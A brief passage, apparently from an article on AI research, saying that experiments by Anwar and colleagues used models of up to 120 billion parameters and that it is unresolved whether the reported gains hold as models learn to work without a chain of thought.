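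These experiments used models with up to 120 billion parameters, all less capable than Astra. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through further training, particularly as models get better at working without a chain of thought.
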